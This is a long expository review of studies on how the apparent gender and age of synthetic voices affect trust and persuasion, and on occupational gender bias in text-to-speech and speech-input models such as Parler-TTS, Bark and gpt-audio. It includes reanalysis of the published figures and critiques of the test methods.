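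What else people know about the machine may matter more. Participants in the Prisoner's Dilemma had little more than a label to predict their partner's choice. With human partners, that label is slightly informative, because women tend to cooperate more in this game. The people who took Busby's calls had a whole conversation in which to judge the arguments. That fits the evidence on rated credibility, where stereotypes seem to predict first expectations better than later reactions.

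The results also differ by the type of behaviour measured. The voice's gender affected how people treated the machine itself (sharing money, exploiting a partner and interrupting an assistant). It had no overall effect on how they responded to what the machine said (changing their minds about defence spending or buying a product). People may treat a female-voiced assistant less well and still take its advice as seriously as a male one's. WordBot doesn't fit either group, because the students using it were neither judging the voice nor deciding whether to believe it.

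This explanation is tentative, because two of the three experiments on how people treat the machine used a label or an avatar, while both telephone experiments used only a voice. Researchers could test this explanation using only a voice by giving people who had just spoken to an AI caller some money to share with the caller.

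## What difference does the apparent age of a voice make?

Most experiments on synthetic voices vary the gender but not the age. The sales calls were an exception, and they showed no overall difference between younger- and older-sounding voices. That may be because people associate both good and bad qualities with every age.

People often stereotype older adults as warm but less competent, and poor with new technology. But in research by Bowen and colleagues, which Goodman cites, people also thought of older adults as wise, calm and knowledgeable, and of younger adults as energetic, healthy and willing to learn. An older-sounding voice could therefore be an advantage in one job and a drawback in another.

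Age stereotypes clearly favour a young voice for advice about technology. They conflict for security work, because a young voice suggests fitness and an older one suggests calm. Listeners might prefer a young voice if they picture a guard chasing an intruder, and an older one if they picture someone watching screens.

Sounding old may be less of a disadvantage for a voice that gives health advice. According to research that Goodman cites, people hold fewer unfavourable stereotypes of older doctors than of older workers in other professions. *Robotic Speech Synthesis* (2022) notes that people sometimes find older male voices more credible and better suited to robots that instruct others. The experience an older voice suggests may therefore outweigh the general stereotype of older workers when the job is to give expert advice.

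Age stereotypes about people don't always carry over to machines. *Bits and Biases* describes two experiments in which people watched a chatbot called Dave, pictured as either young or old. In the first, Dave's age made no difference to how warm or competent he seemed. In the second, people found the younger Dave warmer, although the stereotype is that older people are warmer. However, participants could see Dave's age in the picture, and a voice gives a much less definite impression of age.

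### Four voices giving medical advice

Goodman's experiment on medical advice is the most carefully controlled test of how a voice's age affects listeners. The 77 younger participants had an average age of 19, and the 73 older participants had an average age of 70. Each participant read 24 patient descriptions, each with three possible diagnoses. A voice then named one diagnosis and recommended emergency care, an appointment or treatment at home. Participants rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, and after every six cases they answered 12 questions about their trust in that voice. They were not told that all the advice was correct.

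Goodman made the four voices from two of Amazon's stock voices, Matthew and Ruth. The younger versions were pitched 5% higher than the originals. The older ones were pitched 12% lower, spoke 15% more slowly and wavered slightly. Because the younger and older versions of each voice came from the same stock voice, listeners who trusted one more than the other could not be reacting to a different accent or personality.

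The table gives the average age that listeners heard and their average ratings, adjusted for how much each person tends to trust machines in general:

| Voice | Age heard | Trust (1 to 5) | Likelihood of following advice (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger male | 34 | 3.29 | 5.92 |
| Older male | 43 | 3.18 | 5.66 |
| Younger female | 32 | 3.19 | 5.73 |
| Older female | 39 | 3.24 | 5.79 |

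More than 90% of participants heard the intended gender in each voice, but the changes made the voices sound only seven to nine years older. Most listeners placed the older male voice in middle age (40 to 64), while they split almost evenly over whether the older female voice was middle-aged or younger. Hardly anyone thought a voice sounded 65 or over. The experiment therefore compared voices that sounded in their early thirties with voices that sounded about forty, and can't show how people react to a voice that sounds elderly.

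Listeners trusted the younger male voice significantly more than the older male and younger female voices, but only by about a tenth of a point. Sounding older did not lower trust in general. The older male voice scored 0.11 points lower than the younger male voice, while the older female voice scored 0.05 points higher than the younger female voice. Averaged across both genders, the younger voices scored 3.24 and the older ones 3.21.

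The younger male voice also scored highest on participants' willingness to follow the advice, though the widest gap between voices was only 0.26 points. The listener's age made a bigger difference, with older participants averaging 6.07 and younger ones 5.40. Older participants were also more willing to follow advice to seek immediate care (6.37) than advice to treat themselves at home (5.59).

Even the small advantage of the younger male voice may come from the diagnoses it gave rather than how it sounded. Goodman randomly assigned six cases to each voice before making the recordings, so each voice gave the same six diagnoses to every participant. The sets of cases were equally urgent, but one could still have contained more convincing diagnoses than another.

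Participants' comments do suggest that they noticed age. Only the younger voices drew remarks about youth or inexperience, three for each. Participants described the older male voice as knowledgeable eight times and as unfriendly nine times. This competent but cold impression is the opposite of the stereotype of elderly people, but it matches the usual stereotype of middle-aged men, and listeners did think the voice was middle-aged. The counts are small because only 82 people commented on the voices.

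### A larger gap in trust

Trust differed much more in a study with more extreme changes to the voices. *User Perceptions and Stereotypic Responses to Gender and Age of Voice Assistants* (Watkins, 2021) tested 61 younger adults (average age 19) and 51 older adults (average age 71). They read questions about diabetes aloud to a simulated smart speaker and pressed a button to hear the answers. Before each answer, the screen showed the assistant's past reliability as 45% or 95%, although all the answers were correct. Participants then rated their trust from 0 to 100.

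Watkins slowed the older male voice to 60% of normal speed and lowered its pitch by about 37%, and slowed the older female voice to 48% and lowered its pitch by about 23%. Even so, the older male voice sounded only 46 years old to younger participants and 52 to older ones.

In Watkins's study, the younger voices averaged 71 for trust and the older ones 58, and both age groups of listeners trusted the younger voices more. The abstract mentions no differences in overall trust, but the detailed results clearly show this one. The gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, whereas the largest age difference in Goodman's trust ratings was less than 0.2.

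When the assistant's stated reliability was 45%, people trusted the young female voice most. It scored 65, compared with 55 for the young male voice, 51 for the older male voice and 45 for the older female voice. Watkins had expected people to trust the young female voice least when they thought the assistant was unreliable, partly because of earlier research with pictures of male and female advisers.

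But the voices also gave different advice. In the 45% condition, the young female voice told people who felt low to check their blood glucose, which sounds sensible to almost anyone. The older male voice said that "avocados are lowest in carbohydrates", which is harder to judge without some knowledge of nutrition. When Watkins asked people to explain their ratings, 42 of the 112 referred to what they already knew about the subject, and 42 mentioned how confident the voice sounded. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from what the voices said.

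Speed is another problem because at 48% of normal speed, a five-second sentence takes more than ten seconds, and listeners may have heard hesitation or a fault instead of old age. The older and younger voices also came from different stock voices, so they differed in more than speed and pitch. The experiment shows that people trusted these older voices less, but not that age was the reason.

### Does age count more against a female voice?

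A third experiment points to a double standard. In *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine shopping with a voice assistant that read them product reviews. Each person heard only one type of voice, which was male or female and sounded like someone in their twenties or forties. They then rated how compelling and convincing it was.

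Middle-aged female voices were less persuasive than both middle-aged male voices and younger female ones. Some listeners thought the middle-aged male voices sounded confident and experienced, and one said "it sounded like he had been doing this for a while". Those who preferred the younger female voices tended to call them soft or soothing. People may take age as a sign of expertise in a man but not in a woman.

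The next table shows, in standard deviations, how much trust or persuasiveness changed when a voice sounded older. The figures for Goodman and Watkins are calculated from their published averages.

| Experiment | Approximate ages heard | Male voice | Female voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodman, medical advice | 33 and 41 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Watkins, diabetes advice | early 20s and 50 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
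| Pias and colleagues, product reviews | 20s and 40s | Slight gain | −0.4 |

In two of the three experiments, age counted more against the female voice. Watkins's result has a simpler explanation, since the older female voice was also the slower of the two. Goodman treated both voices identically and found the opposite pattern, but used only one stock voice of each gender, Matthew and Ruth, so the result may depend on something particular to either voice. A double standard is therefore plausible, but the best evidence for it comes from a single experiment with small effects.

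That experiment also provides little evidence about what people would buy. The voice's age and gender had no direct effect on how likely participants said they were to choose a product. Pias and colleagues found only an indirect link. Some voices seemed more persuasive, and people who found a voice persuasive were more inclined to follow the review.

### Do listeners want a voice of their own age?

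In Goodman's experiment, sharing an age group with the voice did not predict trust. This is weak evidence against similarity-attraction, because neither group heard a voice that sounded its own age. The older participants were 70 on average, and the "older" voices sounded about 41. The younger participants were 19 on average, and the "younger" voices sounded about 33.

Participants who felt more similar to a voice tended to trust it more. They rated each voice from 1 (very dissimilar to me) to 7 (very similar to me), and each extra point went with an increase of 0.16 to 0.21 in trust on a five-point scale. Depending on the voice, felt similarity accounted for 13% to 21% of the variation in trust between participants.

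Gender affected feelings of similarity more than age did, at least among young women. They gave the two female voices an average similarity rating of 4.3 and the two male voices 3.2. Older participants gave the older and younger voices the same average, 4.0, perhaps because a voice of 43 seems no more familiar to a 70-year-old than one of 34.

Other kinds of resemblance may matter more than age. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) cites evidence that people like a robot more when its voice resembles their own, even if they don't notice the resemblance. *Busting the one-voice-fits-all myth*, an experiment with 401 people, found that extroverts appreciated an extroverted assistant, but introverts did not respond the same way to an introverted one.

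Older people may also not think of themselves as old. Goodman's older participants said they felt 59 on average, about 16% younger than they were. Goodman cites research by Weiss and Freund in which older people saw themselves as more like middle-aged people after reading negative information about their own age group. An elderly-sounding assistant may remind older customers of a group they would rather not belong to.

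In *I am old too!* (Rızvanoğlu and Yücel, 2022), 60 people in Turkey aged 65 to 75 talked to a smart speaker about life in quarantine during the Covid-19 pandemic. None had used a voice assistant before, and they did not know that a researcher was choosing its replies. Some heard a voice modelled on a 60-year-old man, and others heard one modelled on a 20-year-old man.

Most participants did not identify with the older voice. They thought of new technology as something for the young and wanted to be part of it. One man said the slow speech made him feel old, and wondered whether the assistant spoke that way because it thought he couldn't follow. A woman doubted advice about a Pilates app because it came from "such a weary-sounding old man". The younger voice was much faster as well as higher-pitched, so some participants may simply have disliked slow speech. Participants were also harsher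 about the older voice when it showed little empathy.

Watkins's older participants didn't favour voices closer to their own age. When the stated reliability was low, they trusted the younger voices more than the younger participants did (65 against 55). Older listeners also found younger speakers more trustworthy in a study of human speech by Schirmer and colleagues, which Goodman cites.

The Italian evidence is more favourable to older voices. Cuciniello and colleagues report that seniors preferred older voices than any younger group did. The results may differ from those in Turkey because the Italians chose an age band on a questionnaire, while the Turkish participants had a conversation with an older-sounding voice and could be annoyed by it.

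For many older Italians, whether an assistant speaks at all may matter more than how old it sounds. In earlier research by the same group, 316 people watched animated characters that either spoke or stayed silent. Older people preferred the ones that spoke, and liked female characters better than male ones only when the characters spoke. Adolescents and young adults didn't seem to mind either way. Later, *A cross-cultural survey to identify Seniors’ preferences towards the Empathic Virtual Coach* (Cuciniello, 2022) found that seniors in several countries valued a pleasant, engaging character with a good voice.

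An assistant's speaking style may also make it feel familiar without making it sound old. *Like My Aunt Dorothy* (2023) describes an experiment in which 34 people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 used an assistant that spoke either formally or informally. The middle-aged group accepted both styles about equally, while the older group preferred the informal one. Older participants compared the formal assistant to a librarian or teacher, and the informal one to a husband, wife or other relative.

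### Why experimenters seldom use old voices

Age gets less attention than gender partly because an old voice is hard to make. Changing the pitch and speed of a young voice works only up to a point. Goodman's team found that voices began to sound unnatural when slowed to below 80% of their normal speed. Pias and colleagues made voices meant to sound 60 to 70, but dropped them because listeners in pilot tests had trouble identifying their age. If an altered voice sounds damaged instead of old, listeners may rate it low because of the audio quality rather than the apparent age.

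Researchers therefore have to choose between control and realism. Goodman altered a single stock voice, which kept everything else constant but produced no voice older than 43. Watkins used a different stock voice for each age, which got closer to old age but introduced other differences. Real speech doesn't entirely solve the problem, because listeners tend to underestimate the age of older speakers, so even a perfect copy of a 70-year-old's voice might sound 60.

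Commercial products give researchers few voices of different ages to study. Pias and colleagues note that in 2024 Alexa had one male and one female voice for each accent it offered, and that the main assistants varied very little in vocal age. Newer software may not fill this gap, since the voices that Ross and colleagues generated from adjectives mostly sounded between 25 and 44. Researchers also have less reason to study how people react to older voices when so few are in use.

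Maltezou's doctoral thesis on how people judge trustworthiness from speech notes that earlier research on human voices relied largely on young, white, Western participants. In *'No, not that voice again!'*, Pradhan, Erete and colleagues (2025) observe that little is known about the ages people hear in artificial voices. They asked older adults to choose human characteristics for their own assistant, including its age, gender and race. The participants brought their own stereotypes to the task, and some decided not to customise those characteristics at all. Pradhan and colleagues argue that the design process can build in biases that marginalise older people, so letting users choose a voice may not be enough to remove ageism.

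Voice cloning is a better way to make older voices than slowing down a young one. *Cross-Linguistic Persona-Driven Data Synthesis for Robust Multimodal Cognitive Decline Detection* (2026) describes using a cloning program to produce new sentences with the vocal quality of recorded older people, in order to train software that looks for signs of cognitive decline. The program copies the sound of the voice but not necessarily the rhythm, so the result may still lack the slower pace of many older speakers.

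The same method could finally test whether an elderly-sounding voice is at a disadvantage in security or technical support. Researchers would need to clone the voices of several speakers of each age and gender and have them all read the same advice, so that neither one speaker's voice nor differences in wording could explain the result. Maltezou's collection, with 1,152 recordings of 96 people of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, could be a starting point if the speakers agreed to have their voices cloned.

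## Do speech models themselves link jobs with genders?

A company that wants a voice for a virtual nurse can type "act like a nurse" into a speech model, and the model determines whether the voice sounds like a man or a woman. If nearly all the nurses it generates sound like women, the product contains the stereotype before anyone hears it. Models that also take speech as input can make the link in the other direction, by inferring a job from a user's voice or a gender from what the user talks about.

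### How an instruction becomes a voice

A text-to-speech model of this kind takes the words to speak and the style prompt as two separate texts. It learns to predict sound from text by training on many recordings paired with transcripts and written descriptions. Given a new style prompt, the model builds the sound piece by piece, choosing at random among the most likely continuations. The same prompt can therefore produce a woman's voice once and a man's voice the next time, so any bias appears as an uneven split between women's and men's voices over many attempts.

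A speech model can learn to link a job word with a gender from the labels on its training recordings. In a poster on work in progress, Ross, Markl and colleagues trace the circular labelling of "professional" voices to the point when someone decides that a speaker sounds professional and labels the recordings that way. If the labellers think of men first, "professional" will come to mean a male voice.

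The link can also come from ordinary writing. Language software represents a word partly by the words that appear near it, and in English text "nurse" probably appears near "she" more often than "plumber" does. Gender labels on the recordings then connect "she" with a type of voice. This would explain how a model can associate nurses with a gender even if no recording is labelled "nurse".

### Nurses, guards and fishermen

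In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee tested 109 occupations on four versions of Parler-TTS, an open-source model. They put each job into five templates, such as "Act like a nurse" and "Take on the role of a nurse". They combined these with ten everyday sentences unrelated to work and generated each combination ten times, producing 500 clips per job for each model, or 218,000 in all. A second program classified every voice as female or male.

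A model may favour one gender before anyone mentions a job, so the researchers also made three control groups. One had no style prompt, one used "Act like a person" and three similar phrases, and one used ten sentences about nature in place of an instruction. The table gives the percentage of female voices, with the second and third rows averaged from the published figures:

| Style prompt | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
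| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| "Act like a person" and similar | 81% | 73% | 10% | 33% |
| Sentences about nature | 79% | 83% | 18% | 64% |
| Nurse | 99% | 99% | 76% | 97% |
| Doctor | 91% | 73% | 21% | 49% |
| Receptionist | 99% | 97% | 66% | 99% |
| Housekeeper | 98% | 99% | 58% | 95% |
| Security guard | 84% | 64% | 14% | 51% |
| Police officer | 94% | 83% | 15% | 39% |
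| Fisherman | 10% | 50% | 15% | 39% |

Nurses, receptionists and housekeepers were female more often than every control group in all four models. Doctors were female less often than nurses, by 8 to 56 percentage points.

Security work shows no such consistent pattern. Compared with no style prompt, asking for a security guard made Mini v1 more likely to produce a male voice, but made Large v1 and Mini Expresso more likely to produce a female one. Sheriff voices were 74% to 99% female in all four models, which gender stereotypes don't explain. The models may be reacting to parts of words, since "sheriff" begins with "she". "Manicurist", which begins with "man", produced fewer female voices than no prompt at all in both v1 models. This is only a guess, and Kuan and Lee did not test it.

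Women supplied about 44% of the training hours for all four models, yet with no style prompt, Large v1 produced 76% female voices and Mini v0.1 only 12%. Training on equal amounts of male and female speech would therefore not guarantee equal numbers of male and female voices in the output.

The researchers also measured emotion and speaking rate, and found no significant differences between jobs. Of the things they measured, only the speaker's gender changed with prompts like "Act like a nurse", even though such a prompt sounds like a request for a certain manner.

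### What the residuals measure

Kuan and Lee express the size of each bias as a standardised residual, which compares the number of voices a model produced with the number expected if the prompt had made no difference:

standardised residual = (observed − expected) / √expected

Large v1 produced 3 male voices among 500 nurse clips and about 122 among the clips with no style prompt, assuming there were also 500 of those. That assumption reproduces the published results. If the prompt made no difference, the 125 male voices should have split evenly, with about 62 in each group. The residual for men is (3 − 62) / √62, or about −7.5, so they are clearly under-represented. For receptionist, with 4 male voices, the residual is −7.4. For fisherman, the model produced 52 female voices where 215 would be expected, and the residual for women is −11.1. The published tables omit the minus signs and use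 colour to show which gender the model favoured.

A larger residual doesn't always mean a larger bias. For fisherman in Large v1, the published residuals are 11.1 against no prompt, 22.0 against the "person" prompts and 26.6 against the nature sentences. The three control groups had similar shares of female voices (76%, 81% and 79%) and differed mainly in size, with roughly 500, 2,000 and 5,000 clips. A larger control group makes the same gap more certain, but not wider. Percentage points show the size of the bias better. Asking for a fisherman lowered the female share by 65 points, while asking for a nurse raised it by 24 and could hardly have raised it further.

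The choice of control group can even reverse the direction of the apparent bias. In Mini Expresso, 39% of the fisherman voices sounded female, more than with no prompt (21%) but less than with the nature sentences (64%). The researchers describe a strong and consistent bias for this job across all models, but in Mini v0.1 none of the three comparisons shows a significant shift towards men.

The nature sentences are also an unreliable baseline. In Large v1, a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains produced 37% female voices and one about an orange and pink sunset produced 97%, though neither mentions a person. If two sentences about sunsets can differ by 60 points, a ten-point difference between two jobs may have little to do with stereotypes about work.

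Comparing jobs directly avoids having to choose a baseline. With the same templates and sentences, the four models made nurses female more often than fishermen, by 89, 49, 61 and 58 points. These gaps are large and all in the same direction, so the models clearly treat the two jobs differently, though it is less certain which jobs depart from neutral.

### Instructions that were meant to help

Kuan and Lee then tried to reduce the bias by adding a phrase to the style prompt for 27 of the jobs. The first was "paying attention to diversity", the second was "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female", and the third said that anyone could do the job irrespective of gender. These are some of the resulting percentages of female voices:

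| Model and job | Original prompt | "Diversity" | "Male or female" | "Irrespective of gender" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large v1, fisherman | 10% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Large v1, electrician | 63% | 76% | 90% | 100% |
| Large v1, nurse | 99% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Mini v0.1, mechanic | 9% | 14% | 98% | 46% |
| Mini v0.1, nurse | 76% | 62% | 95% | 65% |
| Mini Expresso, plumber | 44% | 35% | 98% | 76% |

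The diversity phrase worked well for fishermen in Large v1 but made plumbers in Mini Expresso more male. The "male or female" phrase changed Mini v0.1's voices from mostly male to 92–99% female for every job tested. This removed most of the difference between nurses and mechanics, but only by giving nearly all of them female voices. None of the phrases produced a noticeable number of male nurses in Large v1.

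The model may be treating the correction as more description. In its training data, the word "female" presumably appeared with women's voices, so a sentence containing it could push the output toward a woman's voice, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

The researchers' scores for improvement are hard to use. A positive score is supposed to mean less bias, yet Mini v0.1 gets a negative score for nurse when the female share of voices falls from 76% to 62%, which is closer both to an even split and to the model's default. The scores seem to rise whenever voices become more female, even in jobs where most voices were already female. The percentages are more reliable, and they support the researchers' conclusion that a phrase in the prompt cannot be relied on to reduce bias.

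### Words for character

Many customers will ask for a character trait instead of a job. Ross and colleagues tested such requests with ElevenLabs' Voice Design tool, using five words associated with status (competent, confident, educated, intelligent and professional) and five associated with solidarity (considerate, friendly, kind, polite and warm). They generated three voices for each word, all reading neutral scientific facts, and cut the recordings to about one second. Sixty people from the United States and Canada each judged ten of the 30 voices.

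Most listeners heard each of the 15 status voices and 11 of the 15 solidarity voices as male, so the tool mostly produced male-sounding voices whatever the word. The exceptions were all three "kind" voices and one "friendly" voice. The most common age band was 35 to 44 for the status voices and 25 to 34 for the solidarity voices, but the researchers found that answers about age were very similar for all but a few voices.

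The difference between the two sets was statistically significant across the listeners' judgements, but they judged only 30 voices. If four female voices were distributed at random among the 30, all four would land in the solidarity set about 5% of the time. The result for "kind" is harder to attribute to chance, because random placement would make all three voices for at least one word female only about 1% of the time.

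The science facts in the spoken text may have contributed to the male majority, if the tool based the voice on the words as well as the description. Repeating the test with recipes or bedtime stories would show whether they did.

The adjectives affected perceived nationality as well as gender. Listeners mostly heard the "polite" and "educated" voices as British, and for 28 of the 30 voices, more than half of listeners heard the speaker as white. A company that asks only for an educated voice may therefore also be choosing a nationality and a race.

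Even when the prompt specifies a gender, a model can produce a stereotyped version of it. In *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice*, Ross, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied ready-made ElevenLabs characters such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue". They asked 120 listeners to choose three adjectives for each recording from a list of 36. Across all the recordings, which included ordinary informative voices, listeners chose dominant and positive words more often for men's voices and submissive and sexualised words more often for women's.

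The flirtatious scripts explain only part of this. When the six sexualised characters read their own scripts, 57% of the adjectives for the female voices were sexualised, compared with 46% for the male voices. When they read a neutral passage, the figures fell to 36% and 18%. The script therefore made more difference for the male voices, and the female voices still sounded sexual when reading neutral words. One reason may be that the prompts for all three women asked for a "breathy" voice. The study included only three sexualised voices of each gender, so its results are better evidence about some popular products than about speech models in general.

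In *Investigating Gender Bias in Text-to-Audio Generation Models*, Mohsin, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested AudioGen, AudioLDM and Stable Audio, which generate many kinds of sound from a description. They gave the models a range of gender-associated terms, classified the resulting voices with software, and found that the output often followed social stereotypes. These models are not built mainly for speech, so a classifier may have more trouble with their voices than with those from Parler-TTS.

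### A model that showed little bias

The main contrary result comes from Bark, a text-to-speech model that assigns a speaker when the user doesn't choose one. In *Who Gets the Mic?*, Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025) gave it 26 sentences in which a speaker named their job, such as "I work as a developer. I argued with the designer", and ran each one ten times.

On average, Bark used a female voice about 60% of the time, both for jobs stereotyped as male and for jobs stereotyped as female. Gender cues in the text did affect the voice. When the researchers added a first name, such as David or Anna, the voice matched a man's name 89% of the time and a woman's name 80% of the time.

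In the first run, nine of the 26 jobs leaned towards one gender, with at least seven of their ten voices the same, but chance alone could produce about nine, because ten coin tosses are that lopsided about a third of the time. The second run is more informative, because six of the eight jobs that had leaned female did so again, when chance would give about three if Bark used 60% female voices for every job. Of those six, hairdresser, librarian and teacher fitted the stereotype, while chief executive, analyst and cook went against it. Mechanic was the only job that leaned male both times. The gender of Bark's voices therefore probably does depend on the job in some cases, but these cases don't add up to a general stereotype.

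The test may have been too weak to reveal a link between jobs and genders. The example sentence above names a second job as well as the speaker's own. Puhach and colleagues adapted their sentences from a set that pairs a stereotypically male job with a stereotypically female one, so the two jobs could have had opposite effects on the voice. The speaker's job was also part of the words to be spoken, not an instruction to sound like someone who does that job. Testing Bark and Parler-TTS with the same wording would show whether the models really differ.

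Single words with gendered associations had more effect. Sentences with words such as "corset" and "housewife" averaged 65% female voices, compared with 50% for sentences with words that have masculine associations. The words that produced mostly female voices in both runs included the insults "fussy" and "prissy".

### From a voice to a job

Some newer models process a user's speech directly instead of first turning it into text, so they receive the speaker's pitch and accent along with the words. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects the jobs that eight such models assign to people. The study used 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, and each recording by a man was matched with one by a woman who said the same words and had the same accent and age range. The models had to choose which of two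 jobs in the same field, such as lawyer or legal assistant, described the speaker.

The researchers measured the link with a log odds ratio, which is zero when men and women get the same answers and positive when the answers follow stereotypes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value for jobs, 0.63. At that value, a model that chose the stereotypically male job for 50% of the women would choose it for about 65% of the men. Three models, Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2, showed no significant bias.

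Those three were not necessarily fairer. When the researchers asked the models to identify speakers' gender, Gemini Pro was right 99% of the time, but Voxtral was right only 53.5% of the time and Llama-Omni 36%. A model that can't tell men from women by voice can't treat them differently on that basis. Across the models, those that recognized gender better tended to show stronger bias. Holtermann and colleagues point out that standard tests of speech models reward gender recognition, so developers who aim for high scores may increase the bias without meaning to. However, the study covered only eight models, which also differed in size and training.

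Voices had more effect than names. When the researchers gave Gemini Pro the same words as text, with a typically male or female name in front, the ratio for jobs was only 0.23. This suggests that adding speech to a text model can increase its bias, although a name may be a weaker sign of gender than a voice.

### From a topic to a gender

A model can also infer a speaker's gender from what they talk about. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this with five speech-to-speech models. They wrote first-person passages on masculine, feminine and neutral topics, many of them about work, and removed every grammatical clue to the speaker's gender. A clearly male and a clearly female synthetic voice then read each passage in English, Spanish and Mandarin.

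The researchers first asked the models to repeat the passages and checked whether feminine topics made the output voice more feminine. They found no reliable shift, but this is weak evidence that the models are unbiased, because each model answers in one fixed voice and three of the five can't produce any other. An auditor who checked only the output voice would miss any gender associations such a model had learned.

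They then told each model to listen to the speaker's voice and say whether it sounded like a man or a woman. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Conflict, English | Conflict, Spanish | Conflict, Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-audio (OpenAI) | 2% | 29% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live (Google) | 0% | 3% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
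| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 48% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 27% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

In the study, gpt-audio got the speaker's gender wrong in 90% of cases where voice and topic conflicted, pooled over the three languages. That figure is for gpt-audio alone, but one caption in the paper gives it without naming the model, so readers could easily take it for an average of all five models. The simple average of the 15 conflict figures in the table is about 47%.

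The abstract's claim that every model determines gender from the content and not the voice is also too strong. Feminine topics made every model more likely to answer "female" overall. But when the topic and voice conflicted, Kimi-Audio made no mistakes in English or Spanish, and Gemini's answers matched the voice in 80% of the English clips. Only gpt-audio's answers mostly matched the topic in all three languages. Each result for these conflicting clips comes from at most 20 clips, with one male and one female voice per language.

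Liu and colleagues also report the topic's effect as an odds ratio, which measures how much the topic changes the odds of a given answer when the voice stays the same. Gemini's ratio (24.3) was slightly higher than gpt-audio's (21.9), although Gemini made far fewer mistakes. Gemini also relied heavily on the voice, so even a strong effect from the topic often didn't change its answer.

The same assumption may appear when nobody asks the model about gender directly. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence summary using "he" or "she", Step-Audio-2 used "she" in 26% of its gendered summaries of masculine topics and 86% of those of feminine topics. For gpt-audio, the shares were 8% and 52%. Summarising is closer to ordinary use than answering direct questions about gender, since people ask such models to summarise meetings and messages.

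In the study by Holtermann and colleagues, GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to name a speaker's gender because of a built-in safeguard. Liu and colleagues, however, got usable answers for 169 of 180 clips from gpt-audio, which they describe as the same model. The versions or the wording of the question may have differed. Training a model not to judge people by their voices may also leave it relying on the topic when it has to answer, in which case the safeguard would partly explain the mistakes. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects may be different in current products.

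### When the test itself is biased

Many tests of speech models use multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score but can be misleading. In *When Voice Matters*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) played short clips to Qwen2-Audio, an open model, and asked it to pick a suitable continuation from three options. In their basic test, the model avoided the first option, whatever its content. It did so more when the speaker had a female voice, though the difference was small (0.06 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1).

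If a model avoids the first option more often for women than for men, the difference can look like a stereotype or hide one. If the tendency is equal for both groups, it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's results from the other's. Testers can prevent the distortion by presenting each question with its options in every possible order.

The same researchers ran a small test about jobs, with 60 examples based on 15 situations. In one, a doctor and a nurse are on the phone, a voice says the speaker is going to be late, and the model has to identify the speaker. At the least random setting, the model gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 77% for female voices and 60% for male ones. Adding an instruction to go against stereotypes, with an example, lowered the figure for male voices to 43% but raised it to 83% for female voices. The phrases added to Parler-TTS had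 a similarly mixed effect. The written question also contained "he" or "she", so the voice was not the only clue.

### People and software as judges of gender

Most of these studies depend on deciding whether a voice sounds male or female, and software makes this possible for large tests. Kuan and Lee paid three people to classify 400 clips, which took each of them about an hour. At that rate, one person would need about 545 hours to classify all 218,000 job clips. The software agreed with the majority of the three listeners on 391 of the 400 clips. An error rate of about 2% can't explain why one job gets 99% female voices and another 10%, but it could matter for a difference of two or three percentage points.

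The models generated all 400 of those clips without a style prompt. A request for a midwife or a soldier might produce exaggerated or unusual voices that the software handles less well, so a sample of the job clips would have been a better check. Poor audio is also a problem. Puhach and colleagues listened to Bark's output themselves because some of it was incomplete or of low quality.

Software of this kind also usually has to label a voice male or female, even an ambiguous one like Kim's, which a fifth of listeners called neither. Ross and colleagues object that such classifiers treat gender as a fixed property of the sound, when it depends partly on who is listening. Liu and colleagues partly address the problem by using graded scores from two classifiers trained on different recordings. These scores can show that a voice has become slightly more feminine even when its label would stay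 the same, but they still run only from male to female.

Human listeners can report what software leaves out. Ross and colleagues learned about age, accent and race from the same one-second clips, but they tested only 30 voices on people from two countries. What people hear is also what matters for a stereotype, and a classifier only estimates it. An auditor could reasonably use software to sort a large set of clips, then play listeners a sample from every job, with extra clips from the jobs where the software was least certain.

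## Who could be harmed, and how strong is the evidence?

A speech model that gives nearly every nurse a woman's voice does no harm until something follows from it. Critics worry mainly about four consequences, and each depends on several steps:

| Proposed harm | What would have to happen | Who would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Products teach that women serve and men command | People hear an assistant as a woman, get used to ordering it about, and come to expect the same of real women | Women, especially in service jobs |
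| Vocal stereotypes count against real workers | Listeners link voices with jobs, the link affects hiring or promotion, and synthetic voices strengthen it | People whose voices don't fit their jobs |
| Users misjudge advice | A voice changes how far people trust advice, and they act on that trust when they shouldn't, or fail to act when they should | Patients, students, customers |
| Some voices disappear from public use | Developers offer a narrow range of voices, which then replace human speech | People who sound different, including those who speak through a device |

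### Women who serve, men who instruct

The best-known version of the first argument comes from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. Its 2019 report *I'd blush if I could* takes its title from Siri's reply to a sexist insult. According to TechCentral, UNESCO objected that female-voiced assistants made women seem "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers" who respond to a blunt command. UNESCO also criticised Apple and Amazon for how their assistants answered verbal abuse.

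Most of the well-known assistants of 2019 had female default voices, including Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana. Siri was a partial exception because its default voice was male in Arabic, British English, Dutch and French. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) points out that people once expected women to place orders, give reminders, take notes and make calls, which is much of what an assistant does.

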